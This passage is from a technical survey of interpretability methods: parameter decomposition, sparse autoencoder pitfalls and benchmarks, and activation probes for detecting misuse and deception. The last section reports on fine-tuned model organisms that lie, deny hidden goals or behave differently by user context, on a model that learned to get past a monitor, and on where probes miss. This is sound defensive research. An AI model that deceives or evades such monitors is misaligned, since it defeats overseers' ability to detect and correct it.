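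Random choices rarely produce the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore adds an adversary, which is an optimiser that searches for the combination that changes the output most. The method is called VPD, for "adversarial parameter decomposition". The adversary can multiply a subcomponent with importance $g$ by any number from $g$ to 1, so it can remove, weaken or keep an unimportant subcomponent but cannot change a fully important one. The method also adds a penalty on subcomponents that are active very often, because those may combine unrelated functions.

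Testing every combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, with each one kept or removed, prevents two kinds of false explanation. First, two subcomponents can cancel, as when one adds 3 to an output and the other subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together could miss them, but removing only one changes the output. Second, a decomposition could also have a separate component for every training example and use only that one. If the adversary can switch the other components back on, they disrupt the output.

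Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, most of which went unused. About 10,000 had an average importance above one in a million, and by a stricter count, 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Each token used 205 subcomponents on average. The stricter count stayed flat when they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

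Many subcomponents in the attention layers have recognisable roles. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". These subcomponents usually span several attention heads, a structure that transcoders and autoencoders have not handled well. Many heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and one pair of subcomponents accounts for much of this behaviour across heads. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

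The model's loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on, against 2.71 for the original, but rose to 2.94 with only the subcomponents of non-zero importance. The original model had reached 2.94 after 12% of its training compute. VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but the advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives.

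The main unresolved weakness is that a more persistent adversary can break the decomposition. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so after 320 steps the altered model was confidently wrong. The adversary had to use the same changes for all 128 texts in a batch, so the damage was not confined to one unlucky input. Some subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant therefore matter a great deal as a group.

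Complete resistance to an adversary may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add interference of 0.01 to a reading, half of them positive and half negative. The interference cancels, but an adversary that removes the negative half leaves an error of 0.5. A correct decomposition could therefore fail this test. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough, though they think much more is possible than they achieved. Until someone settles this, calling a part "unimportant" means only that the search used to test it did not show that it mattered.

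### Outputs, needs and costs

Training takes most of the compute. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. VPD processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as its target model was trained on, but each training step required several passes through the model. Other researchers can reuse the results with less compute. For example, the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for any model that already has trained transcoders.

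| Method | Output | Needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Directions and latent values at one place in the network | Unlabelled activations, then names for the latents | Hours for a small model, far more for a full set on larger ones |
| Transcoder | A sparse imitation of one MLP layer | The layer's inputs and outputs | One training run per layer |
| Crosscoder | One dictionary shared by several layers | Activations from all those layers | About twice the compute of separate autoencoders for the same loss, at large budgets |
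| Cross-layer transcoder with attribution graphs | A graph of the steps behind one output, including errors | A transcoder for the whole model, and interventions to check each graph | Expensive training, then a calculation for each prompt |
| Parameter decomposition | Pieces of the weights and their importance for each token | The weights, training text and a network that estimates importance | Heavy training, so far on whole language models of at most 67 million parameters |

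## Are the recovered features the ones the network uses?

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of latents whether or not they correspond to anything in the network. The most direct check is to train an autoencoder on activations whose features the experimenter knows and count how many it recovers.

### Tests with known answers

Board games allow this check because the moves so far determine the position on the board. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess or Othello. They measured coverage, which scores each property of the board by the single latent that classifies it best. Shi and colleagues report that the best chess autoencoders reached a coverage of 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. Autoencoders for an untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.11. The trained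 transformer's autoencoders had therefore found information about the board, but much less than linear probes could read from the same activations.

A second score measured how well several latents together predicted a property. It used every latent that was right at least 95% of the time it fired on the training games, and counted the property as predicted whenever any of them fired. The best chess dictionaries scored 0.85, which suggests that many properties were spread over latents that each covered only some positions. This score can also be misleading, because pieces that haven't moved yet are easy to guess. At layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, it was still 0.52, but it fell to 0.01 when the starting squares were ignored.

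Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 features active at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and was set to use about 20 at a time, matching the true numbers. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none of the directions, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them.

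Wrong directions can explain that much variance because there are so many to choose from. Twenty random directions in a 100-dimensional space capture about 20% of the variance, but an encoder that can pick a different 20 out of 3,200 for each input can capture far more. The test was also hard because the layer had 100 dimensions, about the number that the earlier formula for basis pursuit, $k \ln(d/k)$, gives for these values.

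When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in language, each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Autoencoders recover more features on easier problems if the sparsity setting is right, so no single recovery rate applies in general. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK autoencoders on a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, with fewer than two active at a time on average. With four active latents, the autoencoder found all 22 directions. With 13, it found about 11%, although its reconstructions were more accurate.

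### Absorption

Some wrong answers have a lower training loss than the right one. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" along $(1, 0)$ and "is the word *short*" along $(0, 1)$. The second feature is never active without the first, so the word "sun" gives the vector $(1, 0)$ and "short" gives $(1, 1)$. Two dictionaries, each with two latents, can rebuild both vectors exactly:

| Latent directions | Latent values for "sun" | Latent values for "short" | Total activity for "short" |
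|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the encoder weights of the "starts with S" latent are $(1, -1)$, so its value for "short" is $\text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. The "short" latent now supplies the S direction as well as its own. Reconstruction is still perfect and the sparsity penalty is smaller, so this dictionary has a lower training loss than the true one.

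Training can also get there gradually. Shi and colleagues describe a family of dictionaries in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the S direction the "short" latent has taken over. If all directions have length 1, the total activity for "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, while the reconstruction stays exact throughout. The two feature directions here are perpendicular, so the problem doesn't come from superposition. It needs only a specific feature that implies a general one, and an incentive to use fewer latents. TopK autoencoders have no penalty on activity, but silencing the general latent frees a place for something else.

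Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested. Their "short" example comes from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, in which a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for the word itself activated instead. The word latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

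They then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Ablating the latent for that word had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that the word starts with S, even though the latent that appeared to represent this information wasn't active.

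Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 in the Gemma Scope autoencoders and were higher for wider and sparser ones. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces them. The measure also depends on thresholds set by hand and covers only first letters. Someone using a latent as a detector would have trouble noticing the missed cases, because all the texts that activate it look right and finding the others requires a separate method.

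Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to rebuild activations without the later latents. Suppose the first part contains only the "starts with S" latent. On "short", the squared error of that part is 1 if the latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, so absorption increases the loss. In a large 2025 comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka. The nesting imposes a hierarchy on the latents, though, so finding a hierarchy in such a dictionary is not evidence that the network has one.

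### Splitting and hedging

Widening a dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an autoencoder with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. This split seems harmless. One possible interpretation is that a larger dictionary shows finer detail in the network.

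Makelov and colleagues showed that splitting can happen even when there is no finer detail to find. In their example, described by Shi and colleagues, the data form two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so there are only two true features. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalty strengths. The extra latents help describe where each point lies within its cloud. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found that the order of two names, a property with only two values, was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious common theme.

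A dictionary that is too narrow has the opposite problem, called hedging, in which one latent mixes features that tend to occur together. Suppose half the inputs contain only a general feature, giving $(1, 0)$, and half also contain a specific one, giving $(1, 1)$. An autoencoder with one latent and no biases has an average squared error of 0.5 if the latent points along the general feature. The best direction, about $(0.85, 0.53)$, lowers the error to 0.19. The reconstruction loss causes this mixing even without a sparsity penalty.

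Allowing too few active latents also produces mixtures of correlated features, and allowing too many produces mixtures of other kinds. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study suggesting that many commonly used autoencoders allow too few. They also point out that a mixed latent isn't always an error. The network itself may have merged the two features, as the toy model of Elhage and colleagues did when it had too little capacity.

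### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A latent with the right direction may still be useless for detecting the feature, because the encoder determines when the latent fires. Researchers usually test recovery by comparing only the directions, often ignoring the sign.

Bal examined a toy model with 22 stored features, in which features 1 and 8 had nearly opposite directions (an antipodal pair). One latent had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with feature 1 and −1 with feature 8. It fired every time feature 1 was active. It never fired for feature 8, because the encoder sets negative values to zero, so ablating it had no effect on that feature. But forcing the latent to a negative value, which the encoder could never produce, switched feature 8 on with little effect on anything else. A latent could therefore be good for steering a feature even if it can't be used to monitor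 it.

In the better autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features had a matching latent that never fired. Bal's abstract gives a rate of up to 77% for a worse autoencoder, but this is misleading because it counts the closest latent to each of the 22 features, however weak the match. Only one of the 17 latents that never fired met the usual standard of a cosine similarity of 0.9. When Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features had matches that met this standard, and 3 of those had latents that never fired.

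All the silent matches in the repeated experiment came from antipodal pairs, so requiring a positive cosine similarity would have rejected them. Bal also considered only the closest latent for each feature, which could overlook a slightly less well aligned one that does fire. The problem therefore lies partly in how researchers match latents to features. Checking whether the latent fires when the feature is present takes little compute and would also catch absorption.

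Bal applied the same test to a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using probe directions for 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matching latents never fired. The same latent was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Dictionaries of random directions

For language models, researchers have to use indirect scores. One way to test such a score is to apply it to a dictionary that has learned very little. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with either the latent directions (the decoder) or the encoder weights frozen at their random starting values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the latent directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

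In their headline comparison, these controls scored 0.87 for automated interpretability against 0.90 for full training. This score measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description of a latent, which texts activate it. The other scores, for BatchTopK autoencoders at one layer, were:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
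| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, and chance is 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. For the frozen versions, the table shows scores for whichever random starting distribution Korznikov and colleagues used in their main results.

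The soft-frozen version comes closest to full training, but its directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent could therefore point quite strongly towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68.

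The fully frozen directions are the cleaner control, and they do clearly worse at causal editing and reconstruction. Their good probing score is not very surprising, because the encoder still learns when each latent should fire, and a large dictionary will contain some latents that match a given concept by chance.

In the causal test described earlier, Makelov and colleagues tried to change which name GPT-2 small predicts, and for autoencoders they allowed only a few latents to change. Shi and colleagues report that a decoder frozen at its starting values did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. Training therefore finds directions that matter to the network, at least on this task, but the scores people usually report are a poor measure of this.

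### Benchmarks and their audit

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) has become the standard way to compare autoencoder designs. It evaluates more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics. Among the large dictionaries, Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five of the eight, though they were only average at reconstructing activations with few latents.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's evaluations and recommended abandoning two, both of which delete latents and measure the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and checks whether deleting the latents for gender removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one class damages that class's probe more than the others.

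With 500 latents deleted, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin also tested both metrics on artificial data with 16,384 known features, using a perfect dictionary built by hand that contained 4,096 of the true directions and gave the exact value of each feature. Spurious correlation removal, at its usual setting, ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation, also at its usual setting, had almost no correlation with how well an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones.

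The best remaining score was a version of probing with a few latents that uses 113 datasets. When Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, it varied by 0.2%, compared with 23% for one setting of targeted probe perturbation. Simpler probing scores also followed the ground truth on the artificial data, but they clustered near the maximum. At the usual setting, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the autoencoders' average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

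Small improvements are especially hard to measure. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders three times each, and only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

The scores for automated interpretability and causal editing passed the checks for noise, at least in part, but Chanin could not compare them with the ground truth because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words. Korznikov and colleagues' controls also scored nearly as well as full training on these measures. The audit didn't test the absorption measure, so SAEBench's evidence that Matryoshka reduces absorption is unaffected so far.

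### Different dictionaries from the same network

If latents are the network's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding latents from a large autoencoder to a smaller one. Latents unlike any in the smaller autoencoder improved its reconstructions, and adding all of them reduced the error by about 10%, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information in the activations.

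They also trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four latents per direction. In an example Chanin and colleagues cite from earlier work with the same method, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This makes it doubtful that latents are basic units, but nobody tested whether the network uses the smaller parts, so they haven't been shown to be basic units either.

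The share of features that recur across random seeds varies widely between studies. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in another trained from a different seed, but these dictionaries had only 3,072 latents. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues asked in 2026 what the unstable latents contribute. Shi and colleagues report that the stable ones carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run. This would be expected if each run produced different axes for the same space, as in the example of the two directions turned by 45 degrees. A description of one such latent would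 not apply to another run, though the subspace might be real.

### Do larger dictionaries settle down?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) gives a more optimistic account of these differences. If the network has a fixed set of sparse features, the theory predicts that a small dictionary recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary recovers those and some less common ones.

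In the theorem behind this, $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with features listed from most to least common. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant. The sum is the average number of active features per input that are too far down the list to fit in the dictionary. If it is 0.01 and $C$ is 1, the guarantee covers every feature that appears in at least 1% of inputs. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder uses the right number of active latents and that no two features always occur together, although a second theorem allows for hierarchies.

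The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guarantee covers only about $\sqrt{m}$ features, or 362 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents when $C$ is 1. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share of features.

The paper tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 latents. Between 26% and 59% of directions also matched across dictionaries trained on different texts. The median for principal components was 1%, so similarity between the texts can't easily explain the result.

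The standard for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is fairly loose. In the earlier absorption example, the latent for "short" has a similarity of 0.71 to the true direction, so it would count as a match even though it has absorbed another feature. A direction can therefore persist without being exactly right.

The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting will come back in larger dictionaries, and this happened for words starting with "a". With 512 latents, one latent fired on 96% of the words starting with "ab". With 2,048, the general latent fired on only 24% of them, and more specific latents fired on others instead. With 131,072, a general latent fired on 95% of them, alongside the specific ones. The temporary loss disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed more active latents at once, so too strict a limit on active latents was probably a large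 part of the cause.

This is good evidence that the directions are not arbitrary. It is less clear whether the result will hold for the residual stream of a language model, where Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries, although they compared only two sizes, the larger with about 65,000 latents. The embedding study also didn't intervene on the models, so it shows that the features are stable but not that the networks use them. And if dictionaries add features in order of frequency as they grow, the rarest features will appear only in the largest dictionaries.

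### What the reconstruction leaves out

No autoencoder rebuilds a language model's activations perfectly, and researchers sometimes call the remaining error "dark matter". In another 2025 paper, Engels and colleagues (who also studied the circular days of the week) fitted the share of variance left unexplained at one layer of Gemma 2 9B as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. By this formula, about 31% is unexplained with 16,000 latents and 22% with a million. It never falls below 18.6%, though this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured.

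Engels and colleagues found that a linear map could predict the error from the activation vector, with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the autoencoder, so the error isn't just random noise. The size of the error was easier to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95. Large and small dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens, so adding latents mostly didn't fix the hard cases.

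An autoencoder's error can be predictable without containing missing features. If an autoencoder returned every activation vector scaled down to 90%, its error would be the other 10%, which is perfectly predictable and contains nothing new. Engels and colleagues think the error in practice comes from features the dictionary hasn't learned, a dense part of the activations that no small set of latents can describe, and mistakes the autoencoder itself introduces. Shi and colleagues note that separating these sources requires assumptions that may not hold.

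The autoencoder's reconstruction error affects the network's output. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder latents and included the errors as separate parts that they could delete. Deleting the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model's behaviour, while deleting those in the attention and MLP layers did less damage. Some of the disruption may have come from giving later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive.

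## How well can deception and other named risks be detected from activations?

Probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons well enough that Google and Anthropic run them on deployed models, as a first filter that takes little compute. They also detect many of the lies that researchers instruct models to tell. Nobody knows how well they would detect a model that deceives without being instructed to, mainly because there are few clear examples to test them on.

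### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose a detector flags 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A million conversations then include 100 harmful ones, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{106}.$$

Catching all 100 harmful conversations would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make almost half the alarms correct.

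A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a low false alarm rate. For example, a detector that scores 2% of harmless inputs above every harmful one and the other 98% below every harmful one has an AUROC of 0.98, but it detects no harmful inputs at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms.

*AgentDecept* (2026) found a milder version of this with a probe for falsification by agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from Google's Gemini, so it detected signs of falsification in the text and could not have read Gemini's own representation of what it was doing.

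McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations where the model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. It also labelled the six test sets, but their text came from other sources, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language model given the text to read caught 55%, but language models used up to a million times as much compute, since a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

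Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. For example, it flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test set improved the probe significantly.

A probe with many false alarms can still be useful for selecting conversations to check more closely. In the first example, suppose we run a second classifier with the same error rates on the 10,094 flagged conversations. If the two classifiers made mistakes independently, the second would flag about 90 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones, so almost half of the final alarms would be correct. Real classifiers usually share some mistakes, which makes the improvement smaller.

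### Misuse of deployed models

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a two-stage system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every token. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines both. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the false alarm rate is at most about that. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

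The training labels covered whole exchanges, but the probe scores each token. A harmful exchange may open with harmless small talk, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most of the weight in the loss to the tokens the probe scored highest for harm. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This helps explain why adding a probe to a classifier worked better than adding a second classifier.

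At Google, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main difficulty was the length of prompts, which can reach a million tokens. Training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much, so they mostly trained on short ones. A probe that averages its scores over a long prompt can easily miss a short request. If 100 tokens score $+5$ and the other 899,900 score $-1$, the average is $-0.999$, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead finds the request, but a few tokens in a million harmless ones are also likely to score high. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

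| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest token scores | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

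Harmless questions about cybersecurity were harder to classify. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of the short ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1%. In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower weighted error than one of their probes (2.04% against 2.50%), although they write that this probe outperforms every language model they tested. Using the selected probe for most prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide.

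A probe from the AI company Reflection AI clearly beat a text monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) split agent transcripts into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks. The probe carries information forward from token to token, so each score reflects what came before. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. A language model labelled the chunks but skipped any it couldn't classify as harmful or harmless, so the most ambiguous cases probably don't count towards either figure.

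### What counts as deception?

People can usually tell from the text whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Deception is harder to identify because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, and a transcript may not reveal either.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe that several later papers build on. They trained it on pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or to deceive. Their tests included role-played characters, an insider-trading scenario and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, according to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which reuses four of these test sets.

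Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from individual token scores instead of each response's average score. When they followed the method described in the original paper, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

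Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether such test sets measure strategic deception, the kind they care most about, in which a model acts to give someone a false belief. A model that plays a deceptive character because the prompt asked it to may have no such aim. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case the model's false statement is sincere.

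Training can produce deceptive-looking behaviour without any plan to deceive. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a decision-maker who favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It might have worked out how to get past the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing that way. An experimenter could test this by changing what the model believes about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues compare the model to a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a routine and isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

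Researchers can avoid this problem by detecting lies, defined as statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. This makes labelling easier, though it excludes true but misleading statements. Researchers still need evidence of what the model believes.

### From instructed lies to other lies

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared deception in Llama-3.1-70B when the prompt told the model to deceive with deception when the scenario only gave it an incentive. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on deceptive responses and the accuracy on honest ones.

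| Training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on uninstructed deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Uninstructed | 0.980 | 0.934 |

The loss from training on the wrong kind may not be as modest as it looks, because 0.893 was the best result among the settings Luikham tried. Probes used to distinguish fabrication from omission transferred much worse. After training on instructed deception, they correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions. The labels for instructed deception came from the instruction, so a probe could reach a perfect score just by detecting that instruction.

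Other evidence suggests that deception is not a single property. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all types of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the best probe for each type was chosen in hindsight. By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen models also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and that the signal carried over to other prompt formats and languages. But its format tests only switched from one deception template to another, so this is weak evidence about models that deceive without being prompted to.

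Like the truth probes described earlier, lie probes can track a correlate of truth rather than truth itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests that reverse the usual association between truth and a correlate. In one, the model must answer a sum in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it, so a probe that tracks obedience misclassifies both. The other two tests reverse the association of truth with likely answers and with answers that match the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

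Many of the eight also failed on false statements that models made while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant, which is reasonable for protecting users from falsehoods. But by the standards of Smith and colleagues, a probe that doesn't flag the flat-earther's claims may not have missed any deception.

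### Lies that come from training

To get lies that no prompt had requested, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 "model organisms", models with a deliberately implanted problem. One assumes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Its chain of thought mentions this assumption in both cases.

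A probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.52 on the model organisms (chance is 0.5). A second probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The first probe did poorly partly because its threshold came from ordinary chat. Its AUROC on the model organisms was still 0.75, so its scores did contain some information. It also performed at chance when a prompt gave an ordinary model the same secret about gender, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

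A language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven of these model organisms and one of their own. They trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's final statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. At test time they appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This method distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the worst.

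Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well as the main probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. On this test, reading the activations added little beyond asking the model. As in the earlier study, the test used only examples where a chain-of-thought monitor agreed with the label, so it excludes lies that the reasoning did not reveal.

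The eighth model shows that a belief may be readable only in some contexts. It steers business customers towards a particular cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. When the system prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. When it described a free user, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials, so an evaluator who tested only that context would miss the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may not believe it has the goal.

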